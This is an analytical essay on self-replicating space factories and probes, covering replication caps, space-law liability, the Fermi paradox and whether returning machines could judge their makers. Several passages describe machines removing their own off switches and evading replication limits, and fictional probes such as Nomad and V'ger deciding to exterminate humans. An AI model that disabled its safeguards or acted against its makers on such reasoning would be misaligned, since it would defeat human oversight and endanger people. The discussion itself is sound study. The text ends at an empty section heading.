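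Gradual changes are harder to detect than sudden ones. If each machine compares its neighbours with itself and tolerates a difference of 1 percent, a lineage that changes by 0.1 percent per generation is never flagged. After a few hundred generations, it may have little in common with the original. The machines therefore need a fixed reference that they cannot edit, such as a permanent copy of the original description.

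NASA's team considered using machines to hunt small replicators, those of between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, which might become too numerous for people to control directly. Some hunters would attack only one type of replicator. A "universal destructor" would take apart any foreign machine it met, then store the parts and the information. The team noted that hunters whose numbers grow steadily can control an exponentially growing population if they destroy replicators much faster than the replicators copy themselves.

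Timing matters too. Suppose that the makers add ten hunters a year, that each can destroy 100 replicators a year, and that the replicators double yearly. If N is the number of replicators, then in year *n*

N(n) = 2 × N(n − 1) − 1,000 × n

The hunters can wipe out a starting population of fewer than 2,000 self-replicating machines, but a larger one grows faster than they can destroy it. The team added that the hunters would also need careful control.

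### Machines that can remove their own limits

Ellery and Eiben recommend several layers of protection, which they compare to the air defences of a naval fleet. Three independent layers that each fail once in a thousand copies would fail together once in a billion. Ellery adds a final layer to the cap, a computer virus stored in the factory's memory that would activate if the factory began a third copy in one round. The virus would alter the factory's neural networks until they could only output their own settings and were useless for building. Ellery first considered having it cut all the connections in the networks, but stray metal growths called whiskers might bridge the gaps. Dormant code needs regular checks, because an error in it would have no visible effect until the virus was needed.

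Layered safeguards protect well against accidents because unrelated accidents rarely happen together, but a single motive could lead a machine that can redesign itself to remove them all. NASA's team concluded that a machine would probably need at least four abilities to find and disable its own off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. The team did not know whether these four would be sufficient.

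A factory that repairs itself already needs some ability to inspect and rebuild its parts. Leaving the switch out of the stored description would not hide it either, because the computer scientist Richard Laing showed in the 1970s that a machine can in principle copy itself by examining its own structure. The makers could withhold the other two abilities, but the factory would then be worse at handling surprises.

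### Who answers for the copies

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need the state's authorization and "continuing supervision". A state that licensed a self-replicating factory and then stopped monitoring it would be in breach. Under Article VIII, the state that registered an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and the object's owner still owns it after it returns to Earth.

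Articles VI and VIII of the Outer Space Treaty predate any serious plan for machines that build their own successors. Article VIII covers launched objects, "including objects landed or constructed on a celestial body". A lawyer could argue that this includes a factory built on the Moon. That is harder to argue for a tenth-generation factory made entirely of lunar rock, because nobody launched or registered it. Article VI offers a firmer basis for holding a state responsible because it concerns activities, and all the later copying follows from the activity that the state authorized.

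It would also be hard to assign liability for damage caused by later copies. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention of 1972 make the launching state pay for damage caused by its space object. The state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if it was not at fault, but it must pay for damage in space only if it was. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. If a machine many generations removed from the original lunar factory crashed on Earth, the victims would first have to show that it counted as a particular state's space object.

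If a company goes bankrupt, as in Moravec's story of the abandoned research division, the state remains responsible for the machines. Supervision may end, however, unless the licence required the company to set aside money for it in advance, as many governments require mining companies to do for closing a mine. If the state disappears, a successor may accept its obligations, as Russia did for the Soviet Union. Without a successor, nobody would owe compensation, and no government could clearly consent to removing the machines. Space law has no general rule that lets a finder take over abandoned objects, whereas the law of salvage allows this in some cases at sea.

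A United Nations working group on space resources circulated draft principles in 2025 and is due to finish its work in 2027. The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, with rules on debris, cybersecurity and environmental impact. Neither proposal specifically covers machines that copy themselves. A useful addition would be a rule that every copy, of any generation, legally belongs to the state that licensed the original machine.

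### One builder without limits

These limits restrain only the makers who adopt them. A single company, state or hobbyist could omit the cap to save money or grow faster, and one uncapped seed can in time produce as many factories as a thousand uncapped seeds. This is a stronger objection than any of the technical failures, because better engineering by careful makers does not stop others from omitting the cap.

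Careful makers might arrive before anyone who ignores the limits. If 16,000 factories with a cap on copying already stood on the Moon when somebody landed a single seed factory without one, the seed would need about 14 doublings to match them. At one doubling a year, the established factories would have more than a decade to detect and dismantle it, and they would start with far more machinery.

But police that cannot replace themselves wear out. They would need von Tiesenhausen's kind of limit, which allows replacements but keeps the population at a fixed size. If 16,000 factories each lasted 20 years, they would build about 800 replacements a year. If the limit failed in one copy per million, a factory without it would appear about every 1,250 years. Neighbouring factories could probably deal with it if their own inspection still worked.

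Dismantling a rival state's self-replicating factory is harder to justify legally. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim territory in space by occupying it, but Article VIII leaves the factory under the rival's jurisdiction. A state whose machines dismantled it without consent could itself violate the treaty. States would therefore need to agree in advance on which machines anyone may stop.

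With such an agreement, policing could work on the Moon, where orbiting cameras could watch the whole surface. It would be much harder in the asteroid belt, which contains more than a million bodies over a kilometre wide. It would mostly fail around other stars, because machines limited to 10 doublings could occupy only about a thousand of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars.

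## Whether the machines would come back

A machine that escapes every limit on copying itself may still never come near Earth. The farther away it is, the less likely it is to survive the journey back or have a reason to make it.

The table compares four places where a lineage might settle. The slower travel speed, 9 kilometres a second, is what Nicholson and Forgan assume for a spacecraft like Voyager 1. The faster speed is a tenth of the speed of light, a common assumption in papers on interstellar probes, although no spacecraft has come close to it. The travel times assume a straight path at constant speed.

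| Place | Signal, one way | Trip at 9 km/s | Trip at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 12 hours | 13 seconds |
| Asteroid belt | 15 to 35 minutes | 1 to 2 years | 2.5 to 6 hours |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 140,000 years | 42 years |
| Star 100 light-years away | 100 years | 3.3 million years | 1,000 years |

An operator on Earth could signal a lunar factory and get a reply in under three seconds. With a factory near a star 100 light-years away, the same exchange would take 200 years. In that time, factories that copy themselves once a year would go through 200 generations, or 400 at the six-month copying time that Ellery assumed in 2025 for lunar factories.

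A flight to that star and back takes 2,000 years at a tenth of light speed, but the returning machines need not be 2,000 generations removed from those that left, because in most proposals probes copy themselves only at their stops. A lineage that flew straight there, copied itself once and flew straight back would have changed very little, while one that stayed for a thousand years and copied itself every year would have gone through a thousand generations. Ellery calculates that a probe on a direct flight would have to keep working for at least 200 years to cover 20 light-years, with only the spare parts on board. A flight of 100 light-years would take five times as long.

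The makers might not last that long either. A rough estimate comes from a rule by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, which Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, applies to the search for extraterrestrials. The rule assumes that people are observing humanity at a random moment in its technological lifetime. If that lifetime has lasted P years so far, the chance that it lasts at least F more is

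P / (P + F)

Ellery puts P at about 10,000 years, which gives humanity an 83 percent chance of lasting another 2,000. If P is counted from the start of industry, about 250 years ago, the chance drops to 11 percent. At the slower speed, a return trip to the nearest star takes about 280,000 years, and humanity's chance of lasting that long is about 3 percent, even with P at 10,000 years. The rule leaves out everything people know about war, disease or climate, so these numbers deserve little trust. They also apply to humanity as a whole, but the agency or company that sent the seed factory would very probably be gone after 2,000 years, along with its receiving stations.

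### Reasons to head for Earth

A standing order to deliver goods or reports is the reason for returning that requires the fewest assumptions. The order must have survived copying and not been removed by selection, as it was in Anderson's rafts, but the machines need no interest in people. Deliveries from the Moon or the asteroid belt make sense, and a lineage might keep sending metal to a landing site for centuries after the last customer died.

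Deliveries from another star do not make sense. Accelerating one tonne to a tenth of light speed takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, not counting losses or fuel for braking. That equals 39 hours of the world's electricity consumption, using Ellery's figure of 3.2 terawatts. A radio message would arrive in a tenth of the time and take far less energy, so a distant lineage of machines that still followed its instructions would report by radio.

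Machines would return for matter or energy only if they lacked something where they were. Ellery expects the asteroids and moons of other stars to contain much the same minerals as those in the solar system, so interstellar probes would rarely face a shortage that only Earth could relieve. Lunar factories would have more reason to come, since the Moon has little chlorine, copper or carbon. But escaping Earth's gravity takes about 22 times as much energy per kilogram as escaping the Moon's, and the atmosphere adds drag. Carbon-rich asteroids contain carbon and salts and have almost no gravity, so machines looking only for the easiest source might well go there instead.

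The idea that the machines would return to remove a rival assumes much more about their motives. They would have to know that their makers exist, expect harm from them and plan far enough ahead to prevent it. Ellery describes a version of this reasoning for civilizations that know nothing about each other. If each can strike once without warning, striking is the safer choice whatever the other does, so both strike, although both would be better off at peace. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and repeated dealings can lead to cooperation instead. At 100 light-years, the case for striking is weak. The machines' latest news of Earth would be a century old and their attack would take another thousand years to arrive, so they would meet a civilization 1,100 years older than the one they had observed.

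In Williams's *Robots Return*, the robots come to Earth because they are curious about their origins. This motive suits the scenario's last step better than the other reasons, but it assumes machines that value knowledge and still have a record of where they came from. Such a record does not help a machine copy itself, so selection would not preserve it, and it would last only as long as the error correction did. Curious machines could also learn much by listening to radio signals or sending one small probe. Nicholson and Forgan cite a proposal by Freitas that a probe might test a species by camouflaging itself and communicating only if the species is capable of finding it. In that case, the machines could have returned without anyone on Earth knowing.

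Expansion alone might not bring the machines back to Earth, even if they spread in every direction, because it leads away from the place where it began. Wiley assumes that each probe sends its offspring into the half of the sky that faces away from the homeworld. In Nicholson and Forgan's simulation, probes fly only to stars that no probe has visited, which rules out their starting point. A fleet that followed this rule perfectly would reach every other star in the galaxy without coming back.

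The machines could return by accident only if their list of visited stars failed. Nicholson and Forgan admit that no real fleet could share such a list instantly, because signals travel no faster than light. Suppose that machines near the Sun have lost the list and choose their targets at random from the stars within 100 light-years. At the density Ellery gives, 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, each machine has about 17,000 stars to choose from. If 17,000 machines choose independently, the chance that at least one picks the Sun is about 63 percent. A large, disorganised population could therefore come across Earth by accident, but it might well have lost the record of its makers along with the list.

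Distance thus creates a conflict between the third and fourth steps of the scenario. Machines on the Moon could return easily, but they would also be easy for people to watch and correct. Machines around another star would be isolated enough to change but would have little reason to make the trip.

### The argument from missing probes

Nobody has yet sent a self-replicating machine anywhere, so there is no return to observe. The closest available evidence is whether another civilization's machines have reached the solar system. The astronomer Michael Hart argued in 1975 that the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth suggests that there are none in the galaxy. In 1980 Tipler strengthened the argument with self-replicating probes, which any technological civilization would, in his view, eventually send because they are the cheapest way to explore. His case has five premises:

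1. Other technological civilizations arose in the galaxy long before ours.
2. At least one of them built self-replicating probes and launched them.
3. Enough time has passed for the probes to reach every star.
4. The probes, or some traces of them, would still be in the solar system.
5. People would have noticed them by now.

No one has noticed any such machines, so at least one premise must be false. Tipler rejected the premise that other civilizations exist. His critics reject one of the other premises.

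### Whether every civilization would hold back

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that civilizations would not launch self-replicating probes. According to Wiley's summary, they thought a wise and cautious civilization would see the danger that a mutation could lead the probes to wipe out the homeworld or turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. The threat to the homeworld is similar to the return scenario, except that the probes would not be judging their makers.

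Wiley's answers about error checking and intelligent probes concern how great that danger is. Wiley also thinks the two sides imagine different senders. Sagan and Newman's fear fits a civilization slightly more advanced than ours that recklessly adds self-replication to an otherwise ordinary probe, while Tipler's confidence fits one at least a thousand years ahead, with probes more intelligent than any person. Sagan and Newman's picture is more relevant to the return scenario, because people would build their first self-replicating machines at about that level of technology.

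A more damaging objection is that Sagan and Newman's answer works only if every civilization refrains from launching probes. Ellery, following Hart, argues that no explanation based on how societies behave can cover all civilizations at all times, and that a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. If each civilization has a 99 percent chance of never launching probes, the chance that none of them does is about 90 percent with ten civilizations and about 0.004 percent with a thousand.

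A reader of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, replied that different civilizations could hold back for different reasons. They could, but each would still need a reason, so the arithmetic stays the same. A better reply is that the decisions may not be independent. If the danger is real and easy to prove, every civilization able to build the probes might discover it in time. Those that discovered it too late would not support Sagan and Newman's argument, because a civilization destroyed by its own probes would leave the probes behind.

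Wiley estimates how many probes should be in the solar system by multiplying four guesses: the number of societies that ever arose, counting colonies separately, the share that send probes, the number of missions each sends, and the fraction of the galaxy that each mission reaches. The low guesses give

100,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 100 probes

and the high ones give 100 billion. Wiley calls this result absurd and takes it as a measure of how serious the puzzle is. But it depends on the number of societies, which nobody knows. If only ten ever arose, the other low guesses give 0.01 probes, and an empty solar system needs no special explanation. The objection to Sagan and Newman is therefore strong if civilizations are common and weak if they are rare.

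### How long the galaxy would take to explore

Published estimates of how long self-replicating probes would need to explore the galaxy range from about 1 million to 300 million years. According to a figure Ellery cites, stars in the part of the galaxy best suited to life are on average 1.8 billion years older than the Sun, so an early civilization would have had enough time even by the longest estimate. But the estimates rest on very different assumptions, and some of them need correcting.

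Ellery's is among the shortest. It assumes that probes travel at a tenth of light speed, take a few years to copy themselves and produce two offspring each. After 24 generations there would be more than enough probes for every star, and crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light-years would take about a million years. These two figures do not fit together, because crossing the galaxy in 24 hops would require hops of more than 4,000 light-years. For a galaxy of width D, hops of length h, speed v and a stop of s years after each hop, the total time is

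T = D/v + (D/h) × s

With hops of 10 light-years, the probes make 10,000 stops. If each stop lasts five years, the total is 1.05 million years, close to Ellery's figure. Centauri Dreams describes a 1980 design by Freitas in which a factory on the moon of a giant planet produces one new probe every 500 years. Stops of that length raise the total to 6 million years, which is still short compared to the galaxy's age. But the number of generations rises from 24 to 10,000, which undermines Ellery's argument that probes would have too few generations to evolve into predators.

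Nicholson and Forgan simulated, star by star, how probes would explore a box of 200,000 stars. The self-replicating probes build their copies in flight from gas and dust, so they never have to stop. A single probe that cannot copy itself needs about 10 billion years to explore the box under its own power. Self-replicating probes need 5 to 10 million years, or about 1 million if they gain speed by swinging around the stars they pass. Extending the trend to the whole galaxy gives roughly 100 million years for powered flight and 10 million with stellar flybys.

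The figure for powered flight cannot be right. These probes travel at 0.003% of the speed of light, so a direct flight across 100,000 light-years would take them 3.3 billion years. The faster probes reach about 1% of the speed of light and would need 10 million years for the crossing alone. Tipler's argument still holds for any civilization that can build fast probes, but it is much weaker for one limited to engines like ours.

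The simulation also suggests why a probe might take a long time to reach a particular star. When probes used the stars' gravity to gain speed, exploring all 200,000 stars took nearly three times as long as exploring 99 percent of them. This was partly because the first probe to claim a star kept it even when another was closer, so better coordination would shorten the delay. Real probes might coordinate worse, though, because their information would be out of date.

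### Whether the probes would last

Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, questions whether probes would survive long enough to spread. The argument starts from a pattern that Alfred Lotka found in scientific publishing in 1926. If f(n) is the share of authors who publish n papers, then

f(n) = C / nᵃ

where a is about 2 and C about 0.6. So about 60 percent of authors publish one paper and only 0.6 percent publish ten. Peacock proposes that surviving threats follows a similar power law, because a species either gets through each threat or does not, much as a journal either accepts a paper or rejects it. Probes would also meet one threat after another, so even if they could in principle multiply exponentially, few might last long enough to spread widely.

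Peacock presents the power law as a working hypothesis and has no survival data for civilizations or probes. Its effect depends on whether it applies to whole lineages or to individual probes. If it applies to lineages, Lotka's numbers imply that about 0.006 percent would survive a hundred threats, so 10,000 launches would leave fewer than one surviving lineage on average. If it applies to individual probes, copying easily makes up for the losses. Twenty doublings would produce about a million probes, and even if only 0.15 percent survived 20 threats, more than 1,500 would remain.

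The argument therefore depends on threats that could destroy a whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in the shared design or an error catastrophe. An exploding star would destroy only the probes near it, because the others would be light-years away. Peacock accepts that a species spread widely through space would probably be more likely to survive. The same would apply to probes that had already reached many stars, so the power law is a better reason to expect probes to fail early than to expect an established population to disappear.

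### Traces in the solar system

Tipler's claim that people would have noticed the probes is the weakest of the five premises, because nobody has searched most of the solar system closely enough. Telescope searches have found nothing at two points near the Moon's orbit where an object can keep its position relative to the Earth and Moon. A NASA orbiter has photographed the Moon in enough detail to show objects half a metre across, and researchers have found no alien equipment in the images. Ellery's 2025 paper describes software that learned what ordinary lunar ground looks like and picked out the Apollo 15 lander as unusual. Similar equipment lying in the open would probably show up. But another automated method has marked parts of Mars as possibly artificial, so people have to check what such software finds.

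The asteroid belt is much harder to search. According to Ellery's 2022 paper, probes might be on any of about 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids, and finding an object the size of a person would require images with a resolution of 10 centimetres. In that paper, Ellery expected mining to leave large deposits of clay and concluded from their absence that extraterrestrial civilizations do not exist. By 2025 Ellery considered such evidence unlikely to turn up, because self-replicating machines would waste little, their clays would resemble natural ones, and many asteroids are already heaps of broken rock. This change considerably weakens the 2022 conclusion.

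Ellery now suggests looking for the remains of nuclear reactors on the Moon. Probes could have fueled them with lunar thorium, which turns into uranium and then splits, leaving barium and neodymium among its waste. An unusual ratio of thorium to either element might show that a reactor had once run there. Scientists discovered a natural reactor on Earth in a similar way. Uranium from Oklo in Gabon contained too little of the isotope that reactors burn, because a reactor had run there 1.8 billion years ago.

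A search would have to find the waste, because the missing fuel would be too small a share to notice. Ellery imagines 1.5 million factories using almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, out of about 10 trillion tonnes in the Moon's crust. In a million years they would use only 0.04 percent of it. Mining Jupiter for starship fuel would leave even less evidence. Fueling one ship that could brake at its destination would remove about one part in a trillion of the helium-3 in Jupiter's upper atmosphere. Small impacts would also break up and bury any machinery left on the lunar surface, on average within 40 to 80 million years.

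Ellery's boldest suggestion is that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon, perhaps a universal constructor, in exchange for the materials it used. The best hiding place would be among the metal-rich remains of an asteroid, where only a species with advanced mining could reach it. The idea assumes that alien machines would care about fair trade with a species that did not yet exist. It is also almost impossible to test for now, because failing to find a gift could just mean that nobody had dug in the right place.

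Other probes might never enter the solar system. Osmanov (2019), in *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes*, imagines probes about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across that collect material in interstellar clouds. At 1 percent of light speed, they could copy themselves in about six years, and their infrared glow would steadily brighten as they multiplied. The six-year estimate counts all the gas they collect as building material, but most of it is hydrogen, so copying would probably take much longer.

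### What the missing probes can show

How much a failed search counts against alien probes depends on how likely it was to find them if they were there. Suppose we start with even odds that there are probes in the solar system today. If past searches had a 90 percent chance of finding them, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50 to about 9 percent. If the chance was only 10 percent, the probability falls to 47 percent. The chance may be close to 90 percent for large machines in the open on the Moon. It is probably closer to 10 percent for small or buried machines, and for almost anything in the asteroid belt.

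Even a thorough search of the solar system that found no alien probes would be little evidence for or against the return scenario. Perhaps no other civilization ever existed, or none launched probes, and in either case their absence would not show how such machines behave. It would count against the scenario only if other civilizations had launched many probes that then broke down or stopped copying themselves, and the search could not distinguish between these cases because the solar system would be empty in all of them.

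Finding a probe would tell us more than finding none, because it would show that a machine can cross interstellar space and, if another probe had built it, that such machines can copy themselves far from home. It would not show that they go back to their makers, because the probe would have travelled to a system that was new to it. The fact that no probes have been found has even less bearing on factories that people might build on the Moon, which could reach Earth without crossing interstellar space.

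## What it would mean for machines to judge their makers

Machines that reached Earth could do people great harm without judging them. Suppose a lineage from the asteroid belt lands and starts taking cities apart for their copper. It has worked out where the copper is and how much trouble the owners could cause, but it has not decided whether they have done anything wrong.

To judge people is to apply a standard to what they have done, where the result could go for or against them. One way to tell judging from calculating is to ask whether the machines would act differently if their makers had behaved differently and everything else were the same. Machines that would take copper from kind and cruel makers alike are calculating, while those that would spare kind makers even at a loss to themselves are judging. A machine could also do both, by condemning its makers and then leaving them alone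 because an attack would use too many resources.

The machines could judge their makers by their original instructions. A factory built to supply Earth with metal might ask whether people collected the deliveries and sent the parts they had promised. The machines could instead judge by their own interests, asking whether the makers had helped or harmed them. This would still differ from calculating future gain, because a maker who was once generous would get credit even if the machines had nothing more to gain from him. Or they could apply a morality that binds both sides. The makers would then have reason to accept even an unfavorable verdict, and the machines would have to answer to the same rules.

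### Three machines that came back

The robots in Williams's *Robots Return* (1938) arrive too late to confront their makers, but they could still judge them. If they went by the instructions their ancestors were given, the job of companion ended when the last human on the ship died. If they went by their own interests, they would judge humans very favorably, because humans gave them existence and a way to reach a world where they prospered. The plot is closest to this second standard, since the robots want to learn about themselves. *The Next Evolution* counts Williams among the writers who saw robot successors as a way to extend humankind's reach beyond its own extinction, but an author's approval of the robots doesn't show what they would think of us.

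A real machine in their position would have to value its own existence as well as know its origins. Otherwise, the fact that somebody had made it would matter no more to it than any other fact about the past.

The probe Nomad, in the Star Trek episode "The Changeling" (1967), comes much closer to holding a trial. According to a plot summary on the fan site TrekCore, the scientist Jackson Roykirk built Nomad to look for new life and report back to Earth. A meteor damaged it, and it drifted until it met Tan Ru, an alien probe for sterilising soil. The two probes used their self-repair systems to combine into one machine, which believed its mission was to find life and destroy anything imperfect. Nomad mistakes Captain Kirk for Roykirk. *Star Trek the Original Series Rewatch the Changeling* (2015) describes how it examines Kirk's medical records, concludes that its creator is as imperfect as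 everyone else, and shuts off the ship's life support.

Nomad's standard is what remains of two sets of instructions. Nomad collects evidence before it condemns anyone, as a judge would. But the standard requires perfection, which no living thing can meet, so by the definition above Nomad hardly judges at all.

Kirk defeats Nomad by applying its own rule to it. Reactor's *The Changeling* quotes the dialogue, in which Nomad agrees that everything in error must be sterilised, with no exceptions. Nomad destroys itself after Kirk tells it that the real Roykirk is dead, that it mistook Kirk for him, and that it failed to notice the mistake.

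A real machine could acquire a rule like Nomad's without meeting an alien probe. A factory that extended NASA's rule about dismantling unfamiliar machines to people would treat everyone as defective. It would be less likely to apply the rule to itself, because a lineage whose members destroyed themselves at the first mistake would leave few copies, and selection would favour machines that exempted themselves. Kirk's argument would therefore probably fail against an evolved machine.

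V'ger, in *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* (1979), is a fictional Earth probe, Voyager 6, that alien machines rebuilt on an enormous scale. It is returning to deliver everything it has learned. Reflections on Film and Television (2016), a review blog, compares it with Nomad and notes that V'ger believes its Creator is on Earth. *Where Nomad had gone before* (2024), a post on the blog Musings of Middle-Aged Geek, adds that V'ger hopes to join physically with this unknown creator, while Nomad was not looking for its creator. Both machines still set out to rid Earth of its human "infestation".

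V'ger reveres its maker but is ready to exterminate humans because it does not know that they made it. It follows its instructions in dealing with the Creator but relies only on calculation in dealing with people. A real probe could make the same mistake if it lost the description of its makers but kept the order to return, which is much shorter because it needs little more than a command and a position. The actual Voyager probes are better prepared than V'ger in one respect, since each carries a gold-plated record that includes pictures of people.

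Frankenstein's creature, in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, judges his maker by a morality they share, which none of these machines does. He offers to be mild and docile if Victor Frankenstein will "perform thy part, the which thou owest me". *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, by the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), uses this speech as its epigraph. The creature's standard could clear Victor or condemn him, and it gives the creature duties too.

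### Creator or lemur

NASA's team asked how a self-replicating machine with a mind would regard humanity. A machine that builds other machines should understand what a creator is, so it might look up to its own creators as moral authorities. Or it might see people as they see lemurs and chimpanzees, as an old species that was once a step in evolution and is now just another lower animal.

The team leaned towards the first answer. Humans evolved from earlier mammals that did not deliberately produce them, so worshipping those mammals would be silly. But people would plan, design, program and send out a self-replicating machine. The team therefore found it plausible that humanity would play a more active role in any "machine theology" than mammals play in human religion.

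Unlike ancestors, makers design deliberately, which supports blame as readily as respect. Nobody holds early primates responsible for human back pain, but a machine could hold an engineer responsible for a badly designed joint.

The argument also gets weaker with each generation, because the makers designed only the first factory. If every generation replaces 1 percent of the design at random, about 37 percent of the original is left after 100 generations and about 0.004 percent after 1,000. The rest would come from selection, which has no designer, or from other machines, which would then have the better claim to be the creators. The comparison with lemurs fits the scenario more closely than the team's argument suggests. Living lemurs are our distant cousins, not our ancestors, and descend from the same early primates as we do. Machines that returned after many centuries would meet people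 in much the same position, who descended from the makers but had not made the machines themselves.

The team also wondered whether an intelligent machine would have a soul, or think it had one, and whether people who created another race would in some sense be gods. It left these questions open. Being seen as gods might not help people much. Believers have long asked why a powerful creator allows suffering, and machines that thought of their makers as gods might well expect more of them.

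### Whether a creation owes its makers anything

Even machines that knew exactly who made them might owe those people nothing. Philosophers have likewise argued about whether grown children owe their parents anything, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* sets out several theories.

On the view that children owe their parents a debt, they must repay what their parents invested, whether or not the parents need the money. Hardly any philosopher defends this view in its plain form. Even if it were right, the machines might have repaid their debt already. A 100-ton seed factory that sent a million tons of solar cells to Earth would have returned its own mass 10,000 times over. *Duties to Aging Parents* gives two common objections to the idea of a debt. The first is that parents have a duty to provide much of what they provide, and nobody has to repay a person for doing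 a duty. The second is that young children don't choose the benefits they receive. The second objection applies fully to machines, since no machine asked to exist. The first applies only if the makers had duties to the machines.

In *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?*, first published in 1979, the philosopher English (1992) argues that they owe "nothing". In her view, parents' voluntary sacrifices tend to create love or friendship, and grown children have the duties of friends. Those duties depend on what each side needs and can give, and they end if the relationship ends. On this view, a lineage of machines out of contact for a thousand years would have no special duties to anyone on Earth.

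English's critics think she lets children off too easily. Simon Keller, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that people can't excuse neglecting good parents by saying they have drifted apart. But Keller is talking about parents who were once close to their children. Makers who looked after their machines for decades and lost contact in a war might have a similar claim, but not makers who stopped listening to save money on a receiving station.

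Gratitude is a response to good will, so nobody owes it for a benefit that wasn't intended. Most makers in the scenario would therefore deserve little or none, because they built the seed factory to get cheap materials and wanted the machines to exist only as a means to that end. The humans in *Robots Return*, who wanted company, might deserve a little more, depending on how they treated the robots.

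So having made the machines gives people at best a weak claim to special respect. That does not mean the machines may do as they like. A stranger owes me no gratitude but would still be wrong to kill me, and the same would be true of the machines if any morality applies to them.

The makers could try to settle the matter in advance by writing respect for themselves into the machines' goals. If those goals lasted, this might keep people safe, but it would make the machines' approval worthless as a verdict, because their standard could never go against the makers, the reverse of Nomad's fault. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about human-grade AI created with a desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. They want such an AI to have self-respect and the freedom to explore values beyond those its makers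 might impose. In the scenario, that freedom would let the machines judge their makers, who would have to accept that the verdict might go against them.

### Whether intelligence leads to the same morality

People might worry less about that risk if they could rely on intelligent machines to reach moral conclusions that people share. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and many realists expect careful thinkers to converge on these truths. The British philosopher Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

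Better reasoning might lead machines to better moral views. Mathematicians on separate worlds would discover the same prime numbers, and if moral truths are also open to reason, a better reasoner should find more of them. Reasoning can also expose arbitrary distinctions. A machine that objects to its own suffering but ignores equal suffering in others needs to explain why its own is special. Some goals even seem irrational in themselves. Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has his facts right but has no reason to treat Tuesdays differently.

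In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be highly skilled in this sense and still have counting the grains of sand on an island as its only goal.

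Bostrom's thesis is compatible with moral realism. Even if moral truths would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be superb at planning without fully understanding them. If moral truths do not move everyone who understands them, a machine might understand human morality perfectly, as a historian understands the rules of duelling, and not care about it. Such a machine could judge its makers correctly without acting on that judgment.

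Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that uncaring machines are likely. Parfit's claim covers only thinkers whose judgment is undistorted. Machines shaped by selection to copy themselves would hardly qualify, though humans have a similar history and some still care about strangers and animals. The human record is mixed in other ways too. Most people now agree that slavery is wrong, but Aristotle defended it despite his intelligence.

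Machines might also develop moral rules like ours because they face similar problems. NASA's team asked whether ethics belongs only to living things or follows from conditions that any evolving population meets. For instance, machines that trade repairs need some way to deal with cheats, and might develop something like promises and fairness. But such rules would protect trading partners, and people who had been out of touch for centuries would not be partners. The team expected any machine ethics to look as alien to people as the apparent cruelty of many insects. I expect very intelligent machines could follow a moral argument against their makers, but intelligence alone gives little reason to think they would care about its conclusion.

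### What makers owe the minds they create

Schwitzgebel and Garza ask what human makers would owe to an AI with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. They argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between the two must explain it. Some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. Only psychological and social differences count, such as how a being thinks, what it feels and how it relates to others. What its body is made of matters only if it affects those things.

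NASA's seed factory would not meet this standard, because nothing in its design suggests that it could feel anything. A lineage that could reason as people do and also suffer would meet it, even if the ability to suffer arose unplanned after thousands of generations. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) apply the argument to artificial life in general and hold that sufficiently sophisticated beings could have rights even if they had evolved in a radically different material.

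Makers could not excuse mistreating the machines by saying that the machines owe their existence to them. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a human-grade robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the protesting robot to be thankful for the time it has had. They compare the owner to a couple who raise a son happily for eight years and then kill him painlessly so that they can afford a boat. The couple would never have had him if they had expected to pay until he was eighteen, but that does not justify killing him, and the same argument does not justify what the robot's owner does.

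Schwitzgebel and Garza then argue that people who deliberately create such a mind owe it more than they would owe a human stranger, because they have chosen that it will exist and, to a large extent, what it will be like. They must at least give it a fair chance of a satisfactory existence, without features that doom it to pointless misery. The relationship resembles that of a parent to a child, or of a god to a creature if the maker controls both the mind and its surroundings.

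MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) doubts that creators have any such special tie. It argues that parents favour their children out of a deep, hormonal impulse, and that people care about things that look and act like them. People give little moral weight to octopuses and their relatives, however clever they are. This is quite convincing as a prediction of how people would treat a faceless factory on the Moon, but explaining why parents care doesn't settle what makers owe their creations. Schwitzgebel and Garza treat the same bias as a source of error, since people may sympathise with a cute robot that feels nothing and feel no sympathy for an ugly machine that has a mind.

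The duty might also last a long time. The philosopher Weinberg, in *The Endless Umbilical Cord*, argues that parents expose a child to life's risks by creating it. Those risks last a lifetime, so the parents' responsibility does too, although the grown child's independence can limit it. A human grandparent has a weaker duty to a grandchild, partly because the parents chose to have the child. A self-copying factory makes no such choice, because its makers programmed it to copy. The makers' responsibility would therefore extend much further down the lineage, at least until the machines could choose whether to have offspring.

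### What a fair judge could hold against us

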